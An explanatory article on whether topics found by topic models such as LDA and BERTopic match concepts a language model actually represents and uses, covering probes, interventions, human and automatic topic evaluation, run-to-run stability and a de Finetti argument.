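# Do the clusters found by a topic model match the concepts another model uses?

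## What a topic model finds, and what it means for another model to use a concept

A topic model is an unsupervised method for finding recurring themes in a collection of documents. It uses no labels or preset list of subjects, and it returns a set of topics, each of which is a distribution over words or a group of documents. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, fitted a twenty-topic model to WikiText-103, a standard corpus of Wikipedia articles. The top seven words of one topic were *storm*, *hurricane*, *km*, *winds*, *damage*, *island* and *depression*. The researchers labelled this topic "Weather" by hand, and labelled others "War", "Music" and "Sports".

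Someone could also train a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, on the same articles. This is the target model, the one whose internal concepts are in question. Hurricane articles form a clear theme in the training text, and the target model may well have a concept of weather that it uses to predict the next word. The topic model gives little reason to believe this, though, because fitting topics to WikiText-103 doesn't involve the target model. The same twenty topics would come out however long the target model was trained, or if it was never trained at all.

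The inference matters most to people who read a corpus through its topics in order to say what a model learned from it. Topic models are designed for the first step, describing the corpus. *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, by Blei, imagines a reader exploring the *New York Times* archive by theme, moving from foreign policy down to the conflict in the Middle East, and demonstrates the method by fitting 100 topics to 17,000 articles from *Science*. Its case for the method rests on a resemblance between the topics and the thematic structure of the collection. A developer with a large training corpus has a reason to go further, because nobody can read all the pages or the trained network's weights, while a list of topics is short and in English. It is then easy to infer from "this corpus has a weather theme" that "this model learned the theme of weather".

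### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard probabilistic topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced to machine learning. LDA starts from a deliberately simple story about how documents come into being. With $K$ for the number of topics and $V$ for the number of words in the vocabulary, the story runs as follows:

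1. For each topic $k$ from 1 to $K$, draw a distribution over the vocabulary, $\beta_k \sim \text{Dirichlet}_V(\eta)$.
2. For each document $i$, draw a topic mixture $\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$, which gives the proportions in which the document draws on the $K$ topics.
3. For each word position $j$ in document $i$, draw a topic $t_{ij}$ from $\theta_i$, and then draw the word $x_{ij}$ from that topic's distribution $\beta_{t_{ij}}$.

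A draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of proportions that add up to one. A larger $\alpha$ spreads a document's proportions more evenly over many topics, while a small one makes most documents draw mainly on a few. The user sets $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $K$ beforehand.

Take an article about a hurricane and the relief effort that followed, with a mixture of 0.7 weather and 0.3 politics (the numbers here are invented). If the weather topic gives *storm* a probability of 0.03 and the politics topic gives it 0.001, then the chance that any one word of the article is *storm* is

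$$\sum_k \theta_{ik}\,\beta_{k,\text{storm}} = 0.7 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.0213.$$

LDA ignores word order, so shuffling an article's words doesn't change the probability it assigns to the article. The assumption that order doesn't matter is plainly false of language, but it does limited harm if the aim is to find out what an article is about.

Only the words are observed. Fitting LDA means inferring the topics, mixtures and word-by-word assignments that probably produced them, which Blei describes as "reversing" the generative process. The goal is the posterior distribution $p(\beta, \theta, t \mid x) = p(\beta, \theta, t, x) / p(x)$. Computing the denominator requires summing over every possible assignment of words to topics, which no computer can do for a corpus of millions of words. LDA software therefore approximates the posterior, either by sampling from it or by searching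 a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to it. Repeated runs on one corpus can return somewhat different topics.

The weather topic is a list of word probabilities that helps to account for which words occur together. *Km* and *island* are presumably in it because Wikipedia's hurricane articles give distances and name the islands in a storm's path. The label "weather" goes beyond the list, since *rain*, *snow* and *temperature* are all missing from the top seven words, and "tropical cyclones" would suit those words at least as well. Blei and colleagues, who introduced LDA, explain in a footnote that they speak of "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, but "make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness for representing probability distributions over words. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain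 its data, and a set of topics can be useful in that role without ruling out many other ways of dividing up the same corpus.

### Topics from document embeddings

A newer family of topic models clusters documents instead of modeling how they were generated. The best known is *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022). It first uses a pretrained neural network to turn each document into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of documents with similar meaning. Distances become uninformative when vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a second algorithm, UMAP, compresses them to fewer. A third, HDBSCAN, groups dense regions of the compressed vectors into clusters and leaves out stray documents as noise. Each cluster is one topic, so a document has at most one topic, whereas LDA lets a single article be part weather and part politics.

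Only at the end do words come in. The method joins all the documents of a cluster $c$ into one long text and scores each term $t$ by

$$W_{t,c} = \text{tf}_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\text{tf}_t}\right),$$

where $\text{tf}_{t,c}$ counts the term's occurrences in the cluster, $\text{tf}_t$ counts them in all clusters together, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. Let $A$ be 50,000. If *storm* occurs 600 times in the hurricane cluster and 650 times overall, it scores about 2,613. *The* occurs 3,000 times in the cluster but 60,000 times overall, and scores about 1,818. The formula thus ranks *storm* above a word five times as frequent, and the highest-scoring words become the label. The pipeline remains in use; *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) applies it to the evaluation of translated documents.

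In a sense, these clusters reveal what a neural network has learned, but that network is the encoder used in the first stage, and the target model is usually a different network with different training. Grootendorst used ready-made sentence encoders, and recommends any embedding network trained to capture semantic similarity. A weather cluster found this way in WikiText-103 reflects how the encoder arranges hurricane articles, after compression. Grootendorst also tried four embedding models on a collection of newsgroup posts and got similar topic coherence scores, from 0.149 to 0.173. These scores measure how strongly a topic's top words go together. Their stability does little to show that the clusters match the target model's concepts, because two encoders can get the same score with quite different clusters.

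### Hidden states, probes and interventions

To learn about the target model itself, researchers have to look at what happens between its input and its output. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then recomputes these vectors, mixing in information from other positions, and the last layer yields probabilities for the next token. The vector at one layer for one input position is called a hidden state, or activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a hidden state consists of 768 unlabeled numbers. Researchers can divide the network at any layer into an upstream function that maps the article to hidden states and a downstream function that maps those hidden states to a prediction. Anything about the article that affects the prediction has to be encoded in the hidden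 states at that layer.

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a given property from hidden states. For topics, Zhang and colleagues first fit LDA to the corpus and record the mixture $\theta_i$ of each document. They then run the document through the language model and keep one vector $h_i$ for it, either the hidden state at the last token or the average over all tokens. Finally they train a linear classifier $g$ to predict the mixture from the vector, minimising the cross-entropy

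$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{ik} \log g(h_i)_k$$

over the $N$ documents while the language model's own weights stay fixed. They keep the probe linear so that the learning takes place in the language model and the probe has little room to work out the topic for itself. If the probe also predicts well on new articles, the weather share is decodable, as topic mixtures turned out to be in the models they examined.

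How well a probe detects a property depends on how the researcher defines that property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small GPT-style network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent at a middle layer when the probes had to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Similarly, a probe for "weather", as LDA defines it, could do poorly on a network where a probe for "tropical cyclone" would do well.

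An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's hidden states or training, made to see whether the output changes. A common kind removes a direction from the hidden states. If $v$ is a vector of length one that points towards "more weather", the researcher replaces each hidden state $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the predictions before and after. Interventions on training take longer. The CausaLM method, for instance, trains a language model further until its hidden states lose a chosen concept. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) places such work on a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if one changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case). Topic models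 and probes provide associations, while interventions reach the next level but are imprecise. In experiments with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, Ravfogel and colleagues found that changes aimed at gender also altered completions unrelated to gender.

### Four claims about the weather topic

With these tools in hand, "the model has the topic of weather" turns out to cover at least four claims.

1. Weather is a pattern in the data: *storm*, *hurricane* and *winds* turn up in the same WikiText-103 articles more often than chance would bring about.
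2. Weather is decodable from the target model's hidden states.
3. The target model has a distinct unit for weather, such as a particular direction or a cluster among its hidden states.
4. The target model uses weather, in that the information about it in the hidden states makes a difference to the output.

LDA provides direct evidence about only one item in the list, the pattern in the data. Toy networks are enough to show that the other claims need separate evidence.

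Suppose a network is trained on WikiText-103, with the weather pattern still in the text, to sort articles into long and short, and its only hidden state is the word count. If hurricane articles have exactly the same distribution of lengths as the other articles, the word count carries no information about whether an article is about a hurricane, so no probe can recover it. A real language model retains far more than a word count, but a network still keeps what its training objective rewards and can discard the rest.

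Suppose a network stores two numbers between 0 and 1 for each article, measuring how much it concerns the atmosphere and how much it concerns destruction. Climate articles score high only on atmosphere, siege articles only on destruction, and hurricane articles on both. Suppose also that weather is an article's largest LDA topic exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. A linear probe can learn to add them and will then classify every article correctly. Yet if the articles are spread evenly over the square of possible scores, the hurricane articles form no separate cluster, and the network's two units still represent atmosphere and destruction. The probe reads weather along the diagonal, which is one of infinitely many directions a probe could be trained to use, and the researcher found it by supplying the labels.

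Having a unit is the vaguest of the four claims because some direction will fit almost any decodable property. The claim is meaningful only if the unit shows up without the topic labels, for example in clusters that the hidden states form by themselves. Units may also take shapes that a search for single directions would miss. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, according to work that Lee and colleagues survey.

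A network may have a unit that represents weather perfectly and not use it. Suppose one number in the hidden state exactly equals the article's weather share, but every weight from that number to the next layer is zero. A probe will find the number, but changing it will not affect the output. Something similar could arise in ordinary training. If a developer takes a language model trained to predict words and trains it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the weather direction from the first round of training may remain without affecting these judgments.

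However, a model can meet a later condition on the list without meeting every earlier one. In the network with scores for atmosphere and destruction, a later layer might add the two scores and raise the probability of *evacuated* when the sum is high. That network would use the information that makes an article a weather article without having a separate unit for it. Failing to find a weather unit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the concept.

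Lee and colleagues draw the most important of these distinctions between the formation of a representation (the step from input to hidden state) and its use (the step from hidden state to output). They call claims about formation and claims about use "logically distinct" and complain that the literature often conflates them. They also argue that either kind of claim can only be tested for a specified model, layer, feature and set of inputs. A topic defines a feature and comes with a corpus of inputs, but it doesn't specify which network or layer to test.

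### When does a hidden state represent a topic?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions for representation that are widely held in the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests for neural networks. For a network's hidden states to represent a property, they should carry information about it, the network should use that information to perform its task, and it should be possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories of representation can combine in different ways, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

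The information condition is easy to establish. Harding counts information about a property as present when a probe can be trained successfully, and information theory supports this. The mutual information between a property $Z$ and the hidden state $h$ is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $Z$ before seeing $h$ minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected cross-entropy cannot be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that $h$ contains information about $Z$.

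Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. The intervention should make every plausible successful probe for weather less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged. With twenty topics, a probe's uncertainty could rise from near zero to at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, when it gives every topic equal probability. The network counts as using the information if its output then gets worse "in an expected way". In Harding's example, a model that no longer represents whether a subject is singular or plural should become less certain whether to output *is* or *are*. If it switches confidently from *is* to *was*, the intervention has affected something else. For weather, one would expect a model midway through a hurricane article to give *landfall* and *winds* lower probability, with its grammar intact.

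No experiment can check every other property, and Harding treats the full test as an ideal that real experiments approach to varying degrees. That ideal is harder to approach for topics than for grammar. *Island* and *km* are among the top words of the weather topic, so a procedure that removes weather may well remove some geography too. Any loss in performance could then come from the missing geography.

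Misrepresentation is meant to explain a model's failures. Suppose a language model reads an article on the economic slump of the 1930s that often uses the words *depression* and *damage*, and the model begins to predict *winds*. A researcher then corrects the hidden state so that probes no longer detect weather in it, and changes nothing else. If the predictions improve, the original state misrepresented the article. This differs from having no representation of weather at all, because then there would be nothing to correct.

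The test needs a true answer to correct towards, which is hard to supply for the weather topic. English grammar determines whether *waltzes* is a noun in "John danced waltzes across the room", an example Harding uses, but how much of an article is "weather" depends on what LDA returned. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the LDA mixture a proxy for the truth. When the network and LDA disagree about an article, the network may be wrong or may divide up the subject matter in a better way, and a probe's loss is the same in either case.

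Not everyone accepts Harding's list of conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general, and so less useful as explanations. Its own criteria also leave out misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds misrepresentation redundant for its account of belief, but keeps close counterparts of information and use. These disagreements matter little for the weather topic, because the condition in doubt there is use.

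### True to the data or true to the model

Research on explaining the predictions of simpler models ran into the same problem, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The paper studies Shapley values, which use game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. Computing them requires a way to evaluate the model when only some of the features are known. The observational approach uses correlations in the data to infer likely values for the missing features from the known ones. The interventional approach sets the known features by hand, which breaks those correlations.

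A health example shows the difference most clearly. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. Under the interventional reading, a feature's credit in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, not a topic. Body mass index has a coefficient of zero because the model doesn't use it, so it receives no credit. Under the observational reading, it does receive credit because it correlates with features the model uses, most obviously waist circumference.

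They consider both answers valid, and two further experiments show when each is useful. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. An applicant who wants to lower that predicted risk needs an explanation that is true to the model. Hypothetical applicants who changed the features at the top of the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk far more than those who followed the observational ranking, which had spread credit to features that the model ignored. The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A biologist looking for those genes wants an explanation that is true to the data. With a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and drop the others, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking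 did.

The weather topic is like body mass index. It correlates with much of what a language model needs to predict the next word of a hurricane article, and it would do so even if the network worked entirely from other features. In one respect, the topic is weaker evidence of what a model uses than an observational Shapley value is. The Shapley value depends on the trained model's coefficients, whereas LDA computes the weather topic from word counts in WikiText-103 without running the language model.

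## Human judgement and repeated runs: how well defined is a topic?

LDA can produce different weather topics from the same articles, so anyone comparing one with something inside a target model has to choose which to use. A second run may put somewhat different words in the topic, and a run with more topics may separate hurricanes from snowstorms. A good match with the target model might therefore hold for only one run, and a poor match might be due to the run. Researchers have checked how well defined topics are by asking people whether they make sense and by fitting the same models many times.

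### Intrusion tests

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced the best-known tests of topics with human participants. In the word-intrusion test, a participant sees six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in this topic but a high one in another, so participants can't identify it just by its rarity. Most people shown *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow* pick *apple* immediately. The topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder, and guessing would give about 0.17.

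In the topic-intrusion test, a participant reads an article's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each shown as a list of eight words. Three have the largest shares in the article's topic mixture. The fourth, the intruder, is a random topic with a small share, and the participant tries to pick it out. The score for each answer is the log of the intruder's share minus the log of the chosen topic's share, so a correct answer scores zero. If the intruder has a share of 0.001 and the participant picks a topic with a share of 0.2, the score is $\log(0.001/0.2) \approx -5.3$.

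Chang and colleagues fitted three models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The models were LDA, an older related model called pLSI, and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together. Eight paid online workers did each task. LDA did best at word intrusion in most cases, though it did not do well with every topic. Workers easily recognised *artist*, *exhibition*, *gallery*, *museum* and *painting* as a group. LDA also put *taxis* in a topic with *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal* and *republican*, and 87.5 per cent of workers picked it as the intruder. In the document task, workers' judgements matched the model's topics for the article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, but differed for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

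Surprisingly, models that predicted the words of unseen documents better tended to have lower word-intrusion scores. The correlated topic model usually predicted best, but its topics did worst in the tests with people. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log probability per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA and −7.44 for pLSI. Part of this may be an artefact, since the intruder sometimes comes from a closely correlated topic, which makes it hard to spot. The result still matters for a target model that learns by predicting words, because the division of a corpus that predicts best may not be the one people find easiest to read. A topic's readability is therefore a poor reason to expect it inside a language model.

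### Automatic coherence scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, and developers of topic models largely replaced them with a formula. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{NPMI}(u, v) = \frac{\log\left(p_{uv} / (p_u\, p_v)\right)}{-\log p_{uv}}.$$

Here $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities that a short window of text, often ten words long, contains the word $u$ or the word $v$, and $p_{uv}$ is the probability that it contains both. They come from counts in a reference corpus. Suppose that *storm* occurs in 1,000 of a million windows, *hurricane* in 500, and both together in 100 (again, the numbers are invented). If the words were independent, they would share a window with probability $0.001 \times 0.0005 = 0.0000005$. The actual figure is 0.0001, which is 200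 times higher, so

$$\text{NPMI}(\textit{storm}, \textit{hurricane}) = \frac{\log 200}{-\log 0.0001} \approx \frac{5.30}{9.21} \approx 0.58.$$

A pair of words scores 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only occur together. A topic's coherence is the sum or average of the scores for all pairs of its top words.

Earlier studies had found that NPMI tracks human scores for models like LDA. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, asked whether this holds for topic models built on neural networks. They reviewed forty papers that claimed more coherent topics for such models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation. They then tested LDA and two neural models on WikiText-103 and the *New York Times*, with fifty topics per model. They used at least fifteen workers per topic because they calculated that the eight Chang used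 were too few.

A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, but human judgements were mixed. D-VAE did better at word intrusion, while LDA did better when workers rated topics on a three-point scale. The correlation between NPMI and human scores for individual topics was mostly between 0.27 and 0.48. In simulated comparisons of two models, 31 to 48 per cent of the differences that were significant on NPMI did not appear in the human scores.

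One reason may be that NPMI favours obscure words that tend to occur together. LDA's hurricane topic on WikiText-103 began *tropical*, *storm*, *hurricane*, *cyclone*, *depression* and scored 0.394, while D-VAE's began *tropical*, *landfall*, *cyclone*, *utc*, *weakening* and scored 0.446. Workers reported knowing D-VAE's terms only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent for the other two models.

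People can also miss a real pattern in a corpus, so a low human score doesn't rule one out. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* consisted of *bedroom*, *room*, *bath*, *taxes*, *year*, *market*, *listed*, *kitchen*, *broker* and *weeks*, and only 23 per cent of crowdworkers found its intruder. The words come from the newspaper's property listings, and a language model trained on that newspaper could predict words better by recognising a listing.

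Even with specialist readers, word intrusion and automatic coherence do not always agree. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, where ten philosophy students judged topics from 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. They also added a test of the boundaries between topics, in which a participant sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two similar ones. This test can catch topics that are each coherent but overlap too much to tell apart, which word intrusion alone would miss.

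### Language models as judges

Recent evaluations often use a language model in place of human judges. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), for instance, uses one to rate a topic's keywords from 1 to 3 and to look for intruders, and also uses NPMI and other automatic scores.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to what users of topic models do. An annotator reads fifteen keywords and seven documents from a topic, writes a label for it, and then judges how well seven more documents fit that label. People and six language models did this for topics from LDA, BERTopic and a neural model, fitted to Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people's agreement about fit for LDA's topics was 0.71 on Wikipedia but only 0.31 on the bills. Agreement reached 0.80 for clusters built from Wikipedia's own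 category labels, so the task itself was clear enough. LDA did at least as well as the two newer models. NPMI was essentially uncorrelated with people's rankings of the topics (−0.18 to 0.01). The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a single human annotator.

Matching a single annotator is a weak test when annotators disagree, and their disagreement is a sign of a poor topic. Language models may also share habits. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found that models judging themes in text agreed more with each other than with people, and sometimes rated a theme as completely aligned where people saw gaps. The choice of human judges also matters. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61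 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, although both panels' combined ratings were reliable. The same could easily happen with topics from a specialist corpus.

If the target model itself is the judge and labels *storm*, *hurricane* and *winds* as "weather", this shows only that it can interpret a list of English words when asked. It could do so without representing, while it reads an article, the share of the article that LDA assigns to weather, and without using that share to predict the next word.

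### From a word list to a label

Topic models output numbers, so someone has to name each topic. In *ProxAnn*, one LDA topic from the congressional bills had the keywords *act*, *consumer*, *credit*, *employee* and *card*. Its labels included "Individual Protection Laws" and "Labor and Employment Legislation", which would lead a political scientist to quite different bills. One label for a BERTopic topic with the keywords *yard*, *season*, *team*, *yards* and *league* was "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players", though *yards* suggests American football. Hoyle and colleagues consider the labels consistent on the whole, and they are consistent enough for many purposes. Testing a target model requires more precision, because "labour law" and "consumer protection" would need different probes.

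Many users interpret topics without reading the documents. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) examined fifty studies from outside computer science that had applied LDA or a variant to text. The purpose of 47 was to discover categories for people to read, and 33 of those relied on the topics' word distributions alone.

Researchers then tend to use the label instead of the list. "Weather" is broader than the hurricane words, so a researcher might test a language model with articles about snow and drought. A positive result would not show whether the model has anything like LDA's topic.

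### Seeds, settings and the number of topics

In the 2022 study, Hoyle and colleagues also fitted LDA and D-VAE ten times each to 14,000 Wikipedia articles, with fifty topics and randomly chosen settings. They picked the weather topic from one run of each model and looked for its counterpart in the other nine. The topic they picked from LDA contained *storm*, *tropical*, *hurricane*, *winds*, *depression*, *mph*, *september*, *damage*, *cyclone* and *system*. Even its most distant counterpart kept nine of the ten words, with *season* in place of *damage*. D-VAE's most distant counterpart had lost *storm*, *hurricane* and *winds* and contained words like *southwestward* and *intensifying*. A reader could label both D-VAE versions "weather" and miss how much the words had changed.

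Across all topics, they measured the distance between matched word rankings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to the top of the list. When only the seed changed, LDA's average distance on the Wikipedia articles was between 0.22 and 0.31. The rankings of documents within each topic changed much more, with distances from 0.50 to 0.70. Some of this may be harmless reshuffling among documents with nearly equal shares of the topic. But Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states to predict exactly these shares, so the probe's target could change in another run even if the word list looked familiar.

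Other measures give similar results. *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports a hundred runs each of LDA and of a method that factorises the table of word counts, all on one news corpus with seven topics. Average agreement between the runs' document groupings was 0.78 for one method and 0.66 for the other, where 1 would mean identical groupings. Topic models that cluster embeddings also vary between runs. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that standard implementations agree at only about 0.72 on a scale corrected for chance. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into learned directions, also give different results with different random seeds.

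The number of topics changes which topics a model finds. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) settled on 20 topics, but at 40, separate topics appeared for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells. The 20-topic model had presumably merged stroke with something else. Stability across repeated runs didn't determine the choice of 20, since it stayed high even above 25 topics.

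Formal criteria for choosing the number of topics can conflict. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, fitted LDA with 13 to 28 topics, fifty times at each setting, to posts from twenty online newsgroups. The topics' top ten words were most repeatable at around 20 topics. Their full word distributions were most repeatable at 13, the smallest number tried, and NPMI was highest above 20. The effect of the seed also depends on the number of topics. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), which compares the overall semantic structure that LDA produces, found that the seed mattered most with five topics and least with 200. In the Wikipedia experiments, by contrast, the distance between matched word lists was smallest with the fewest topics. The two studies evidently measure different kinds of stability, so a claim that a topic is stable is incomplete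 without the measure used.

Topics also depend on preprocessing, the cleaning of the text before modelling. Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns to help their participants, which would probably have deleted *september* from the hurricane topic. Vocabulary size affects some models more than others. When the 2022 study raised it from 5,000 to 15,000 words, with 25 topics and varying settings, the distance between runs on Wikipedia rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for LDA and from 0.46 to 0.67 for D-VAE. Such choices are easy to overlook. In the 2021 review, twelve of the forty papers had preprocessed their datasets inconsistently, and nine described the procedure ambiguously.

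### Words that occur together and words of the same kind

Methods also group words by different criteria. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes thematic relatedness from taxonomic similarity. *Coffee* and *mug* are related because they play different parts in the same scene, while *coffee* and *beer* are similar because both are drinks and one can often replace the other in a sentence.

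Their examples from Reuters news compare LDA with BERT-KT, which clusters word vectors from the language model BERT.

| LDA | BERT-KT |
|---|---|
| *dollar, rate, exchange, currency, market* | *rise, increase, fall, decline, drop* |
| *growth, government, economic, economy, inflation* | *president, chairman, minister, secretary, chief* |
| *gold, reserves, production, ounces, mine* | *make, continue, reduce, support, remain* |

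LDA's word lists read like the subjects of news stories. BERT-KT groups *rise* with *fall* because they fit the same slot in a sentence, even though they mean opposite things.

To measure the difference, Xiao and colleagues trained a network to score any pair of words for similarity and relatedness, using 71,346 pairs rated by three language models. On a separate set of 659 pairs, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 for similarity and 0.51 for relatedness, so they are fairly rough for any one topic. They applied the network to 17 topic models on nine corpora. Models built on word co-occurrence generally leaned towards relatedness, while those that cluster embeddings directly leaned towards similarity. BERTopic uses embeddings but scored close to LDA, because it chooses its topic words by their frequency in each cluster. Using a neural encoder therefore doesn't determine whether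 a model's topics group similar words or related ones.

The models kept roughly the same order on all nine corpora, which included scientific papers, news and forum posts. This suggests that the kind of grouping depends largely on the method. The co-occurrence models were better at sorting documents by subject, and the embedding-led ones were better at finding the same documents for synonyms such as *increase* and *rise*. A language model predicting the next word of a market report could plausibly use both the subject (currencies) and the class of word that comes next (verbs of rising and falling). If it does, someone who looked only for LDA's topics inside it would miss the word class.

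### Which topics are worth testing?

A defender of topic models can reply that some topics are more stable than others. LDA's hurricane topic kept almost the same vocabulary across ten runs, and quite different methods find some of the same topics. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about education, matched eleven BERTopic topics to eighteen from LDA and graded the matches from exact to weak. One partial match involved the words *llm*, *law*, *tax* and *bar*. BERTopic gave posts about the LLM, a law degree, their own topic, while LDA grouped them with general discussion of degree programmes.

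Combining runs draws on the topics that recur across them. In the 2022 study, Hoyle and colleagues pooled the topics from ten runs, clustered similar ones and averaged each cluster. With one set of choices that worked for all five models, the combined version matched human categories better than the median single run in 97 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that recurring topics are more useful to people. They are also better candidates to look for inside a target model.

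Topics that recur across runs can still be wrong, even under conditions that should favour LDA. Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 artificial corpora from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each corpus with 50 seeds. The fitted topics generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true ones. When the true topics shared no words, LDA recovered their top ten words but not their full distributions. They ran the software with default settings instead of those used to generate the data, which may explain part of the error. More seeds would not necessarily help, because every run on a corpus uses the same sample, with the same accidental features, and two different sets of topics can fit the data equally well.

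A sensible way to select topics is to run the topic model with several seeds and score each topic separately, because an average over all topics hides the unstable ones. For the hurricane topic, the word lists from the base run and its most distant counterpart share nine of eleven distinct words, an overlap of 0.82. The matching should allow for topics that split or merge between runs. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) does this by letting one topic match several in another run, so that only topics that fail to reappear are penalised. The next step is to vary the vocabulary and the number of topics, and to try a method that groups words on a different principle. Several people should then independently label each surviving topic and apply their labels to documents they haven't seen. If they disagree about which documents fit, the topic is probably too broad to test. For each remaining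 topic, the quantity to look for in the target model is the topic's share of each document, averaged over the runs in which the topic recurred, and the label serves only as a name.

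## Mathematical results: when must two models of the same data share latent variables?

LDA finds the hurricane topic in almost the same form on every run, so it is a fair candidate to look for inside a language model. There is also a mathematical argument that the topic should be there. A language model learns to predict the next word, and if a document's words come from a mixture of topics, predicting them well requires estimating the mixture. The argument is sound for the artificial documents that LDA describes and weaker for real text. Even for artificial documents, it doesn't show which topics the language model has, because different sets of topics can generate the same documents.

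### From the next word to the topic mixture

A sequence of words is exchangeable if reordering the words leaves its probability unchanged. LDA assumes this of every document. By de Finetti's theorem, a classic result in probability theory, any exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely has the same probabilities as a process with two steps. The process draws a hidden quantity $\theta$ at random and then draws each word independently from a distribution that depends on $\theta$:

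$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta.$$

The probability of the next word is the probability of all $n+1$ words divided by the probability of the first $n$:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \frac{\int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)\, d\theta}{p(x_{1:n})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)$ divided by $p(x_{1:n})$ is the posterior $p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})$, which says how plausible each value of $\theta$ is after the first $n$ words. Therefore

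$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta.$$

A model that predicts every next word correctly gives the same probabilities as averaging over this posterior, whether or not it does anything like that calculation.

In LDA with known topics, $\theta$ is the document's topic mixture, and the equation becomes simpler. A word's probability is a weighted sum over topics, so only the expected weights matter:

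$$p(x_{n+1} = y \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_k E[\theta_k \mid x_{1:n}]\; \beta_{k,y}.$$

This is the same sum that gave the probability of *storm* in the invented hurricane article, but it uses the mixture expected from the words so far instead of the true mixture.

Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the twenty topics to WikiText-103, expect to find topic mixtures in language models because of this equation. They derive a similar equation for BERT, which learns to fill in masked words instead of continuing a text. BERT has to predict all the masked words from a single posterior given the visible words, while a left-to-right model can update its posterior after every word.

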